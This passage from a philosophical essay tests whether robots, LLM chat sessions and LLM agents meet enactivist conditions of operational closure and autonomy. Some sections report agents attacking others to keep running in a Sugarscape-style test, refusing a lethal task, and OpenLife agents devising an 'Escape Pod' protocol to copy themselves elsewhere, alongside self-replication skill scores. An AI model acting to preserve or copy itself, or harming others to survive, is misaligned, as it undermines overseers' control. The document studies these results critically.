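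Rafiee and Sutton never mention operational closure by name, although they base autonomy on autopoiesis, which implies it. They also don't ask which processes in an agent depend on which others, or specify whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. The answer affects what kind of closure the agent could have. A robot that protects its battery may have a closed loop of activities. A program that rehearses its skills to avoid forgetting them might have something like closure of habits. Only an agent that maintained its hardware could close the loop that today's computers leave open. Rafiee and Sutton say that their concepts still need precise, testable versions, and closure would be a good candidate for one.

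### The designer's problem

An engineer tells a robot to keep its charge between 40% and 80%. The robot learns to do this very well and changes its plans whenever its charge nears 40%. But if the engineer had set the lower limit at 30% or 50%, the robot would have kept to that just as well. The robot seems to be applying the engineer's standard of success rather than one of its own.

*Interoceptive machine framework* instead holds that internal variables influence an agent's reward, choices and exploration in ways that "cannot be reduced to externally defined objectives". This is true in the sense that nobody can list in advance which actions will be good for the agent, because that depends on its state at the time. But the engineer still chooses the variables, their ranges and the weight λ.

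Froese and Ziemke illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical robot from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, which has to keep moving on a table without falling off. They add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. An experimenter could then count each crossing of the middle as a failure, but crossing would make no difference to the robot.

One reply is to evolve the agent, or let it learn, so that nobody designs it directly. But the designer still shapes the result. An evolutionary algorithm usually needs a score for deciding which candidates reproduce, and the engineer writes the score, as Di Paolo did for his light-seeking robots. Thomas Ray's Tierra, a simulation from around 1990, had no such score. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory, and parasites evolved that used other programs' copying instructions. Ray still had to write the first self-copying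 program by hand. This fits Thompson's point, cited by Froese and Ziemke, that natural selection presupposes organized individuals and so can't explain how they come to be organized.

Designing only the conditions works better than designing the agent itself. Ikegami and Suzuki did not specify their cell's limits; its membrane fails when links decay faster than repairs can replace them. Froese and Ziemke go further and demand that the designer have "no direct influence at all" on the agent, which is too strict. A designer can keep adjusting the rules of a simulated chemistry until something lifelike appears, and it is hard to say when this becomes designing the agent.

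It may also be unnecessary, because organisms didn't choose their norms either. Natural selection gave *E. coli* its attraction to sugar, but we still regard finding sugar as the cell's own goal. Having norms that came from outside shouldn't disqualify a robot either. This is a good reply about origins, since an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell assembled by chemists would need sugar just as much as the original.

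The reply doesn't show that the robot resembles the bacterium in other ways. A mutation that made *E. coli* swim away from sugar would be a mistake by the standard of the cell's own network, because the network would run down. But when an engineer changes the robot's target from 40% to 50%, the robot may have no standard of its own by which the new number is better or worse.

A useful test, then, is whether the engineer can be wrong about the norm. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with a deliberately reduced genome of 473 genes. Their first designs, which relied on what biologists already knew, didn't produce living cells, and they couldn't say what 149 of the genes in the successful version did. They had decided what went into the genome, but they had to find out what the cell needed. (They also had to put the genome into an existing cell, so they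 hadn't built an organism from scratch.)

By this test, the robot with the 40% limit has a small norm of its own. If the robot needs 45% to reach the charging station, the engineer has set the limit too low, and the robot's loop of activities will stop. This is a mistake only with respect to that loop, because the motors and chips will be fine. With a simulated energy score, whose limit is extrinsic, there is usually even less for the engineer to get wrong.

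| Route | Closed network | Precariousness | Mutual structural change | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining habits | Behaviour and markers sustain each other, but the body is left out | Only because a rule makes unused markers fade | The robot's controller changes, its surroundings hardly do | No in the 2014 model, where harmful habits also grow stronger |
| Rewards for staying in bounds | None in most simulations, and at most a loop of activities in a real robot | A rule usually ends the run, though a real battery does run down | The agent changes while it learns, and may use up resources | Yes, but towards limits the engineer chose |
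| Empowerment | Claimed, but the argument fails | Has to come from somewhere else | Possible but not required | Yes, where danger and loss of options go together |
| Free energy | A Markov blanket doesn't establish it | Not established by the model | Beliefs can change, but critics object to the fixed set of variables | Yes, but towards expectations the engineer usually supplies |
| Simulated cells | Yes among the simulated processes, no for the hardware | Yes, within the simulation | The membrane changes shape and the cell alters the substrate around it | No |
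| Fatty-acid bubbles | A small loop of membrane and reaction | Yes | The bubbles grow or shrink and use up their supply | No |
| Protein-making mixture | Partial, since ribosomes and container come from outside | Yes, because it stops if it can't renew its proteins | Not shown | No |

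## Applying the tests to language models and their agents

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and calculates which token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends. A stored set of weights, a conversation with a chatbot and an agent that runs for months may all involve the same model, but they are different systems, and an investigator has to test each separately.

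| System | What is in the loop | What outsiders supply | What changes through interaction | What would decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model at rest | Nothing, because no process is running | The weights, the storage and any copies | Nothing | The disk, over years |
| Chat session | Each token affects the calculation of the next one but doesn't enable it | Weights, hardware, electricity, the program that runs the model, and prompts | The text so far, the user, and sometimes saved notes about the user | Nothing that the conversation maintains |
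| LLM agent with lasting memory and tools | The agent's notes steer its work, and its work produces new notes | All of the above except a steady supply of prompts, plus the program that keeps restarting it | Its notes, and whatever its tools can reach | Very little, since unused notes stay on the disk |
| Agent with a budget | Money pays for work, which in principle earns more money | The same, plus nearly all the money so far | The same, plus its balance | The balance, and with it the activity |

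### A trained model at rest

Suppose a company stores a newly trained model on a disk and nobody uses it. Closure is a relation among processes, and the stored model has none, so the investigator has nothing to map. The company keeps copies because the disk will eventually fail, but the model does nothing to make them.

A frozen *E. coli* cell is as inactive as a language model stored on disk, but when the cell thaws, it goes back to making its own enzymes and membrane. A model loaded into a computer goes back to predicting text, which doesn't repair the disk or the weights.

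In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge LLMs by the three requirements for agency in *Defining Agency*. They conclude that LLMs do not sustain themselves as individuals or generate their own norms, and are at most partly the source of their interactions with their surroundings.

The argument about norms starts with training. Given the words "Elephants don't play", an untrained model might rate "purple" as the most likely next word. A training program compares this prediction with the word in the original text, "chess", and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model doesn't set this standard or the one used in later training, when people rate its answers or other models rate them by rules that people wrote.

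As with *E. coli*'s attraction to sugar, the standard's outside origin matters less than whether the system now depends on meeting it. An LLM does not depend on meeting it. Barandiaran and Almendros write that an LLM is not the product of its own activity and "is not even directly affected by it". A chatbot's weights stay the same no matter how many wrong answers it gives.

### A chat session

In a chat session, a program gives the user's message to the model and gets back one token. It adds the token to the text, gives the longer text to the model, and repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends its turn. This can look like operational closure because the model's output keeps becoming its input.

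An investigator can test whether a language model's earlier output enables its later calculations by replacing the model's last sentence with random words. The next calculation will still run, though it will probably produce a different token. Earlier output therefore influences later calculations without enabling them, just as a heater changes a thermostat's reading. The hardware enables the calculations, and Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it works the same way whatever it processes.

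Nothing in the session is precarious either. If the user leaves halfway through, the transcript stays as it was, and she can continue a year later. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that LLMs aren't linguistic agents, partly because they have nothing at risk. For people, even small talk somewhat affects their standing with others, and a job interview can matter a great deal. An LLM has no self-producing processes that a bad answer could endanger.

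Some of their supporting evidence is dated. They show an April 2023 session in which ChatGPT lost track of the conversation, and they cite a study in which 25 jokes made up over 90% of the 1,008 that ChatGPT told. But improvements in chatbots don't refute the argument about risk, because a chatbot that always kept track of the conversation and never repeated a joke would still lose nothing if the conversation failed.

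### Learning within a conversation

An LLM can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a user writes "bread: daerb" and "stone: enots", the model may complete "river" with "revir". Researchers call this in-context learning. In a 2026 symposium paper, *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, Vieira and Gabora propose that in-context learning is a temporary kind of closure that forms when the prompt arrives and dissolves when the prompt changes.

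They build on Kauffman's catalytic closure, in which a group of reactions starts from outside "food" and makes everything else it needs, including any catalysts that aren't food. In an LLM, the food includes the tokens in the prompt. The reactions are steps of "attention", in which the model combines information from different tokens:

new representation = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Each *v* carries information from one token, and each α is that token's weight. The model calculates a "query" from the token it is working on, and this query helps to set the weights. Vieira and Gabora treat the query as the catalyst. They regard the process as making its own catalysts because earlier steps produced the query.

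The difficulty is that this kind of closure doesn't require a loop. Suppose A and B are both food, and A speeds up a reaction that turns B into C. That single reaction qualifies, although C does nothing for A or B. An LLM's calculation looks like a long version of this. Each layer works on what the previous layer produced, and no later layer helps to produce an earlier one. Each new token does go back to the first layer, but that layer would run just as well on a random token.

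Vieira and Gabora's experiments don't fill this gap, because neither examined in-context learning in an LLM. In the first, a simulated network of 20 elements and 50 possible reactions, a large self-sustaining group appeared quite suddenly once each element had about a 13% chance of catalysing each reaction. In the second, they trained a tiny language model, and its attention became more focused. They describe both experiments only as illustrations. They also claim less than the word "closure" might suggest, since they accept that current systems lack lasting closure and organize their activity around the user's goals.

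Rubin and colleagues describe in-context learning, memory, tool use and training on human feedback as "engineered approximations of closure". They accept that these features take LLMs beyond one-way calculation, but object that the resulting loops don't regenerate the constraints that make them possible. This seems right for a chat session. The weights, chips and program that shape the conversation are the same at the end as at the start, and the conversation did nothing to keep them that way.

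### What chatbots and users change in each other

A chatbot could lack closure and still be structurally coupled to its user. The two interact repeatedly, but whether the chatbot's structure changes depends on what it keeps from their conversations. The transcript is more like a momentary state, because a new chat starts without it. Many chatbots also save notes about the user, which are a better candidate for structure. An investigator could test whether the notes affect the answers by sending the same message many times to two copies of a chatbot that hold notes on different users, then comparing the answers. The weights stay the same throughout, even if the company later trains its next model on the conversations.

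The user may change more deeply. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, argue that people incorporate chatbots in two ways, by gaining skills, as they would from any tool, and by picking up the chatbot's ways of using language. When someone writes an email with an LLM, for example, both produce parts of the text and adapt to the situation, though not to the same extent.

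Cuffari and colleagues worry about how smooth conversations with chatbots are. In the enactive theory they use, people develop by dealing with friction in their conversations. A friend who hears about the same problem repeatedly may get tired, start to worry, or disagree with how the speaker describes it. A chatbot can keep the same tone throughout, and someone can set it to agree every time. The user then has to contribute more to making the exchange meaningful, which Cuffari and colleagues call "susceptive sense-making".

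According to the same theory, two parties make sense of something together only if both are autonomous and remain so. Cuffari and colleagues deny that a person and an LLM can do this in the strict sense, because the model has no constitutive autonomy to gain or lose. The user's autonomy may still grow or shrink, for instance if she becomes a better writer or can no longer write a difficult letter alone. This is a conceptual argument, and measuring how much chatbots change their users would require comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

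A chatbot and its user can therefore change each other lastingly, as a boot and a foot can, but only the user is a self-maintaining system. Because the chatbot has no closed loop, its remaining the same chatbot after the interaction is little evidence of autonomy.

### Agents with memory and tools

An LLM agent can work for long periods without a user. Software calls the model repeatedly, saves notes between calls, and lets the model use tools such as a web browser. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare LLM to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what to do next. The notes saved between calls serve the same purpose for an LLM agent.

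A bare LLM only responds to prompts, but an agent that writes a plan and follows it partly determines what it will respond to next. An investigator could test this by deleting the plan, keeping the surroundings fixed, and checking whether the agent's later actions change. Such planning weakens one of Barandiaran and Almendros's objections. They accept that agents are the source of their interactions to a greater degree than bare LLMs, but still deny that agents sustain themselves or have norms of their own.

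Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the task as well as the user. He ran agents on six models, with three runs of ten cycles for each model. The agents could save memories and send messages to a human operator, and their prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want".

All 18 agents found something to do. Seven carried out projects, including all six that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. Another seven philosophized about their own nature, including all three that ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and the remaining four experimented on themselves. One agent invented a variant of a search algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program for it that it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. Another wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle.

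Birhane and McGann suggested that if LLMs were under any pressure to communicate, they would probably already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. Szeider's agents chose their own topics, but they had been prompted to do so. Szeider thinks the differences in their preferences probably come from training data and model design rather than self-awareness. An agent's choice of topic is therefore poor evidence that it has anything at stake.

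The agents didn't keep themselves running either. The software started each new cycle regardless of what the agent had written in the last one, so an agent that produced nonsense would also have run for ten cycles. The notes affected later work, but they would have stayed in the database even if the agent had never run again.

### Agents that can die in a simulation

Researchers can design an agent that stops running if it uses up a limited resource. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested LLM agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which agents gather resources on a grid. Each move used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source added 50. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy.

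In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

In another experiment, the prompt told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only 33% of the time when the route crossed a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

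Masumori and Ikegami conclude that LLMs acquire something like a survival instinct from human writing, since nobody gave the agents survival as a goal. But the researchers told every agent in its prompt that it would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others to take theirs. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They suggest that its earlier attacks may therefore have reflected a real survival instinct, but it seems at least as likely that the model was responding to how the prompt described the situation.

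The samples are also small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's change may have been from five attacks to one. In the treasure experiment, an agent that turned back at the poison may just have been trying to do its task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure.

Even a reliable survival instinct wouldn't establish closure, because an LLM agent can behave as if it might die without having an organization that could break down. Death in this world meant that a number reached zero and the program deleted the agent, which Beer and colleagues would call an extrinsic limit. The model behind the dead agent was unharmed and could immediately run another one.

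### OpenLife: agents on a real budget

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on the internet in *OpenLife*. They ran six agents, using four LLMs, for about twelve weeks up to mid-June 2026, and the experiment was still running when they wrote. The agents had no assigned task. They could use online services, write to people and one another, and receive payments. Each call to a model reduced the agent's budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death.

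In this design, the agent needs money to call the model, the calls produce work, and people might pay for the work. If they paid enough to cover the calls, the agent's activities would form a closed loop, much like those of the delivery robot that recharges itself.

In practice, the loop never closed, because no agent earned enough to keep running after the $600 starting balance ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents going with $15 a day. Around day 79, an agent named sami published a book of 20 of its essays. On day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, a third of one day's allowance and the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. The sale didn't enable sami's activity, since sami would have kept running on the allowance without it.

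Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the low earnings. Many websites require phone verification or other proof that the user is human. The agents were also much worse at finding work that would keep them running than at solving problems somebody gave them.

The agents did adapt to some extent. When mass posting brought little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce and to building relationships. But they also had outside help. Early on, the software woke an agent every five minutes, even at night, which used up most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and only later let the agents set it themselves.

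The agents' self-written files are the best candidate for closure of constraints in the four systems. One file, SOUL, describes who the agent is, and another, POLICY, describes how it should act. The software gives both to the model whenever the agent wakes, so each file can influence how the agent rewrites the other. Masumori and colleagues call this rewriting "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop".

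But the two files don't keep each other in existence. A file doesn't wear out the way an enzyme does, so SOUL would still be there if the agent never touched POLICY again. An investigator could also delete SOUL and see whether the agent could still write a usable POLICY. It probably could, because it would still have its memories and model. The weights steer the agent far more than either file does, and the agent does nothing to maintain them.

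The agents also became much more active without prompting. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first, almost all the messages were replies. The default instructions described the agent as a personal assistant without goals of its own and told it to stay silent when idle. In late April, the researchers replaced these instructions with a description of the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of spontaneous messages then rose steeply and stayed high after the allowance began, even though the agents wrote less overall.

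The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged on its own, since they changed other things during the same period. The problem may be worse than that, because an instruction to stay silent when idle suppresses the messages they were counting. Removing it should raise the count even if nothing else about the agents changes.

The agents' self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart, although their conversations with one another did not. Masumori and colleagues call this change in the writing individuation, but say that their measure compares what the agents wrote about and doesn't show stable personalities. The agents ran on different models and worked on different projects, so some divergence was likely. Barandiaran and Almendros require a different kind of individuality, in which a system produces or sustains itself.

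There are other reasons for caution. The researchers created accounts for the agents, repaired failures, and added new parts to the system during the run, often at the agents' request. The agents could find out that they were part of an artificial life project, which may have prompted some of what they wrote about themselves. Masumori and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and describe its memory and learning systems as partial steps towards closure. They write that "we claim neither closure nor autopoiesis", and the evidence supports their caution.

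An agent that earned enough to pay its own running costs for several months would change part of the verdict. Its activities would then form a closed loop, which would be precarious because the agent would stop if its income stopped. But its files would survive, so somebody could add money a year later and restart it, just as someone can recharge a delivery robot whose battery has run out.

### Long tasks and self-replication

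Language models' task autonomy has improved much faster than their ability to earn a living. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about four minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

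These figures are almost irrelevant to closure. A time horizon of 16 hours measures how hard a task the model can complete, not how long it can keep itself running. The evaluators supply the task, the computer and the standard of success. A model could reach a time horizon of a year and still do nothing to maintain its weights or hardware.

The UK AI Security Institute has also reported that models' scores on the component skills of self-replication have risen. This finding is more relevant because an agent that could rent a new server and copy itself there when the old one failed would be replacing something it depends on. OpenLife's agents developed a protocol for a similar purpose and called it Escape Pod. It requires the group to agree that an agent's host has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent can move elsewhere.

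Even so, replication and self-maintenance are different abilities. A mule maintains its body but usually can't reproduce, while a computer virus copies itself without maintaining itself. High scores on separate skills don't show that an agent would combine them to keep itself going. An agent that did combine them, and paid for its servers, would have a more durable loop of activities than any of OpenLife's agents, but it would still move between machines that people build, power and repair.

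## Whether the conditions are necessary for autonomy or an analogy

No language model or agent so far has maintained its own parts, and OpenLife's agents didn't even earn enough to cover their running costs. How much this matters depends on whether an agent has to be operationally closed to be autonomous.

Task autonomy clearly doesn't require operational closure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes a standard from robotics under which a program that runs calculations in the background all day can be highly autonomous, regardless of who maintains the computer. The dispute is about whether an agent can have goals and standards of its own without closure.

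### The argument for necessity

Enactive writers usually say that it can't. Their reasons amount to an argument in four steps:

1. An autonomous agent acts on norms of its own.
2. A norm is an agent's own only if something is at stake for the agent.
3. Something is at stake for an agent only if its existence depends on what it does.
4. An agent's existence depends on what it does only if the agent is a precarious, operationally closed network.

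If all four claims are true, no agent without closure is autonomous. The core of the argument is Rafiee and Sutton's claim that normativity "arises from the agent's need to maintain its own organization". On this view, self-maintenance even affects perception, because an agent perceives what is relevant to keeping itself going.

*E. coli* fits every step, since a cell that swam away from sugar would be making a mistake that could kill it. But one example can't show that every autonomous agent must work this way, and each of the four claims has critics.

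### Autonomy without norms of one's own

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody else retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. If one agent builds another and gives up all authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step, even if its builder chose all its goals. The ability to keep oneself running is a separate property, which an agent under orders can also have.

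Under this definition, a language-model agent that its owners had abandoned on a prepaid server would be autonomous until the credit ran out, even though it maintained nothing. A conscript on duty, whose cells maintain themselves and who may have his own views about the war, would not be autonomous. The definition seems useful for deciding who is responsible for an agent or who may stop it, but it doesn't refute the enactive argument, which concerns what makes a norm the agent's own.

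Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, keep closure but drop self-maintenance. They call a system self-determining if causes that originate inside it affect the system itself. They argue that a circle of causes isn't enough, because in a steady circle nobody can identify which cause started an action. They therefore combine causation, which takes time, with constitution, which doesn't. Gears partly constitute a clock, for example, so the clock changes at the same moment as its gears.

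Their simplest system has four lines:

*b* := *F*(*a*)

*c*₀ := *G*(*b*)

*c*₁ := *H*(*b*)

*F* :∼ *B*(*c*₀, *c*₁)

The mechanism *F* turns an influence *a* into a result *b*. That result sets *c*₀ and *c*₁, which together constitute *F* in the last line. Two loops therefore run from *F* through *b* and back to *F*. The influence *a* is outside the system because it isn't part of either loop.

Ohmura and colleagues require at least two such variables for a reason from the philosophy of mind. If *F* depended on *c* alone, any change in *F* would already involve a change in *c*, so *F* couldn't also cause that change.

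A garden sprinkler can meet this definition. Suppose its controller multiplies the forecast hours of sunshine by *c*₀ and adds *c*₁ to get the minutes of watering. With *c*₀ = 2 and *c*₁ = 1, a forecast of three hours gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 minutes. The controller then uses this result to reset *c*₀ to 10 − 7 = 3 and *c*₁ to 7 − 5 = 2. The next time the forecast is three hours, it waters for 3 × 3 + 2 = 11 minutes, because its earlier output changed how it responds to the forecast.

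Nothing is at stake for the sprinkler. Ohmura and colleagues don't claim it would be fully autonomous, since they treat self-determination as only one aspect of autonomy. Their definition shows that a system can have a well-defined closed boundary without maintaining itself, but it gives no reason to regard the watering rule as the sprinkler's own norm.

The requirement for two variables also looks fragile, because Ohmura and colleagues allow a single variable to be a list of numbers. An engineer could write *c*₀ and *c*₁ as one list, and the sprinkler would then fail the definition without any physical change.

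### Norms without anything at stake

Another way to resist the argument is to explain norms by how an agent makes decisions. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) requires an agent to treat some norms as limits it may not cross, instead of penalties to weigh against benefits. A program that loses 1,000 points for lying will lie to gain 1,001. According to the paper, an infinite penalty doesn't solve this, because the program is still maximizing a score and the mathematics becomes unstable. For instance, if every action carries a tiny risk of a lie, every action has an expected score of minus infinity, and the program can't choose between them. The paper instead requires a separate state in which an action is forbidden.

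This condition does not require the agent to maintain itself. But the norm an agent responds to might be somebody else's prohibition, built in by an engineer. The condition therefore concerns how an agent responds to a norm and leaves open what makes the norm the agent's own.

A hunger striker is a harder case for enactivists, because she acts on a norm that is surely her own, and acting on it may kill her. They can reply that only a living being, which already has needs, could care enough about anything to go on hunger strike. This is plausible, but it means only that an agent must have something at stake, not that each of its norms must serve its survival. They could also say that she is preserving a way of life, much as Barandiaran's webs of habits preserve themselves. In that case the relevant closed network isn't her metabolism, and a robot with suitable habits might have one too.

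The claim that something can be at stake for a system only if its existence depends on what it does also needs care. A completely paralysed patient on a ventilator can't do anything, in the ordinary sense, to stay alive, yet a great deal is at stake for her. To keep the claim, enactivists have to count the activity of her cells as something she does. But then the stakes don't depend on behaviour, and watching a machine act to stay switched on can't show whether anything is at stake for it.

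Engineers sometimes describe stakes more broadly. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists four kinds of "operating conditions" for an agent, which concern survival (the resources it needs for its vital functions), safety and security, the ability to improve, and acceptance by other agents. In the paper's example, a factory delivery robot can work effectively only if other agents accept its deliveries as reliable.

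If they stopped trusting the robot, it would do its job badly but would still exist. An enactivist would say that only the factory has lost something. That seems right, but it is circular as a defence of the argument, because it assumes that a loss is an agent's own only if it threatens the agent's existence.

### From stakes to a closed network

If a university scraps any robot that doesn't deliver parcels, each robot's existence depends on what it does. The same is true of a chatbot that its developers withdraw when it performs badly. In both cases, people outside the system create this dependence, so the last step of the argument is false as stated.

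Enactivists can repair the argument by requiring the dependence to run through the agent's own processes. The last step is then close to a definition of precarious closure, but the step before it needs more support. Enactivists still have to explain why a threat from an agent's own decay should give it a stake if a threat from its owner doesn't.

The best answer is probably that the owner's standard can change while the robot stays the same. One university might scrap a robot that another would keep, but a bacterium that stops maintaining its membrane falls apart whatever anybody thinks of it. This difference explains why the standard belongs to the bacterium, though not why meeting it should matter to the bacterium.

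Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, defends the enactive view of organisms but finds that precarious closure among processes is too weak a condition to support it. She imagines a robot playing swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The swinging ball triggers the robot's arm, and the arm's hits keep the ball swinging. Each process would run down without the other, so the pair is closed and precarious. If the robot could also hit harder in the wind, the pair would start to look adaptive, but Nave still doesn't think it should count as an agent.

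Her two reasons are that neither hitting nor swinging helps to obtain electricity, and that both the robot and the swingball set stay intact when the game ends. The first objection would not apply to the delivery robot, because it charges itself, but the second would.

Nave's larger example is the control centre of Britain's National Grid, which keeps the voltage steady, for instance by telling a power station in Wales to release water from a reservoir when demand rises. The centre needs electricity too, so a long enough blackout would stop it once its backup generators ran out. But its transistors and wires would survive, and it could resume work when the power returned. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, don't last without the activity that replaces them. Nave therefore concludes that purposes require closure of constraints.

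She also points out that bacteria can reorganize their metabolism, and she doubts that anyone can describe a network specific enough to pick out one organism but flexible enough to include all its changes. She prefers to identify an organism by following it through time, with each stage producing the next. The bacterium's norm then can't be to keep one particular network going, which makes it less clear what the organism has at stake. By the same reasoning, an artificial agent could change its organization completely and remain the same individual, as long as each stage produced the next.

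### Whether closure gives a system a direction

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, question whether closure explains purposes. They start with Evan Thompson's example of sucrose, which is the same molecule whether or not anything eats it but is food only for an organism that can use it. Thompson takes this to mean that a bacterium's closed organization gives it a perspective from which sucrose has value.

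Maturana began with the same kind of closed loop and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In his view, a closed system has no inside or outside for itself, and only an observer distinguishes the organism from its environment. Villalobos and Ward think his argument is the stronger one. Unlike an arrow, a circle has no beginning, end or direction. If sensing affects movement and movement affects sensing through the environment, then the environment is one more link in the loop, and nothing about the loop makes it the target of the rest.

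They don't think selectivity provides a direction either. A candle flame needs oxygen and not nitrogen, but nobody says that it values oxygen. Similarly, the water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the tea bag. They allow that closure and selectivity might provide a direction together, but enactivists would have to explain how.

The circle argument works well against loops of sensing and movement. It is less convincing against a network of production, because *E. coli* makes its enzymes and membrane but not the sugar in its surroundings, and that difference exists whether or not an observer draws a boundary. The difference still doesn't show that the sugar has value for the cell, since a flame doesn't make its oxygen either. An enactivist could point out that a cell, unlike a flame, rebuilds its constraints and adapts before it runs down. Villalobos and Ward mention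 adaptivity but don't examine it, and they accept that the enactive view might be right for other reasons.

Their argument doesn't refute the claim that closure is necessary, because closure could be required for purposes without producing them, just as a fire requires oxygen but oxygen alone doesn't start one. But the argument does weaken one of the main reasons for believing the claim, which is that closure seemed to explain where purposes come from.

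### Closure as the ground of agency

*A Matter of Time* takes the intermediate position that closure is the basis of agency but not yet agency. It separates four conditions that other writers often run together:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints that make it what it is, while matter and energy flow through it.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system tends to maintain the conditions for its survival.
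- **Agency:** the system also anticipates, and uses this to change its coupling with the environment selectively.
- **Open-endedness:** the system can rebuild the variables and norms that define its future survival.

These aren't stages that every system passes through in order, and the paper allows for exceptions. A simple cell that rebuilt its own enzymes and membrane but couldn't anticipate anything would be autonomous in this sense without being an agent. Returning reliably to a stable state wouldn't make a system an agent either, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can do that. An engineer who achieved closure of constraints would therefore still have to build the part that anticipates and acts.

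*Syntactic Autonomy* (Rocha, 1999) adds a different requirement, that an agent have a "private syntax", a system of symbols of its own. Rocha thinks no interesting kind of closure or autonomy exists without one. Without stored symbols, he argues, an agent's next action depends only on the present state of its interaction with the environment, and the boundary between agent and environment is largely arbitrary. A stored symbol such as a gene stays the same while the cell's activity changes, and the cell can use it at any time.

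Stored descriptions also make copying easier. An enzyme that copied itself by inspection would have to unfold to expose its inner parts, but a cell can build a new enzyme from its gene.

Computers store many symbols, but engineers chose the codes, so the syntax isn't private to the machine in Rocha's sense. His requirement also shows that a precarious system can contain stable information. The information in a gene stays much the same, but the cell has to keep repairing the DNA that carries it.

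### From cells to communication

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann extended closure from biology to society, which he argued consists of communications, not people. A communication consists of information, its utterance, and somebody's understanding of it. Communications lead to further communications, as a question leads to an answer or a court's judgment to an appeal. People's thoughts form separate closed systems, which are structurally coupled to society but aren't part of it.

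Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, reports John Mingers's objection that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from interactions between people. Mapping the dependencies supports Mingers. A spoken question is over before the answer begins, so it enables the answer only indirectly, through a person who hears it and then answers. The answer depends directly on that listener, and communication doesn't produce listeners.

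A conversation meets a weaker condition, since there would be no answer without the question and the conversation ends if nobody replies. Luhmann's claim that communications produce one another could therefore be literally true if indirect enabling relations count, but it looks like an analogy if it means they do so the way a cell produces its enzymes.

Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, apply Luhmann's theory to language models. Programmers are tightly coupled to ordinary software, because their code dictates what the machine does and they treat unexpected results as faults. A language model is also coupled, more loosely, to society through its training text, which contains patterns nobody programmed. Zönnchen and colleagues conclude that the model is more than a tool but doesn't make sense of anything for itself.

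To do so, it would need what Luhmann called re-entry, the ability to use the distinction between itself and its environment within its own operations. Scientists do something similar when they ask whether their methods for separating true claims from false ones are sound. A language model can write "Is this step correct?", but Zönnchen and colleagues think it does so because those words are a likely continuation, not because it is reflecting on its work.

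Zönnchen and colleagues hold earlier descriptions of technology as autopoietic to the same requirement. In 2011 André Reichel described technology as a closed system that distinguishes what works from what fails, and later writers applied his idea to ChatGPT. Zönnchen and colleagues call these uses of autopoiesis more metaphorical than systemic because none of them shows how the technology could achieve re-entry.

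But re-entry is the wrong test for closure, because it concerns whether a system can reflect on itself. Zönnchen and colleagues say that even the immune system can't do this. *E. coli* presumably can't either, though it is a standard example of autopoiesis. Their better objection is that a running neural network can't reproduce its own components. Yet they conclude that language models assert themselves "by their operational closure". This is hard to reconcile with that objection unless closure means only that a computation follows its own rules.

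In *Autopoiesis Without Life*, De Stefano (2025) calls machine-learning systems allopoietic because they produce outputs for others and depend on human goals, data and infrastructure. But he says generative models can disturb the communication through which society reproduces itself, with what he calls "quasi-autopoietic effects". For example, a chatbot might invent a quotation that one newspaper prints and others repeat, and a later chatbot might be trained on those articles. People keep this loop going, and newspapers would still be published without the chatbot.

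On both accounts, the closed system of communication, if there is one, is society, and the chatbot either participates in it or disturbs it. Even if Luhmann is right about society, contributing to its communication doesn't make a chatbot operationally closed, just as contributing to a cell's metabolism doesn't make sugar a self-maintaining system.

### What would make the use literal

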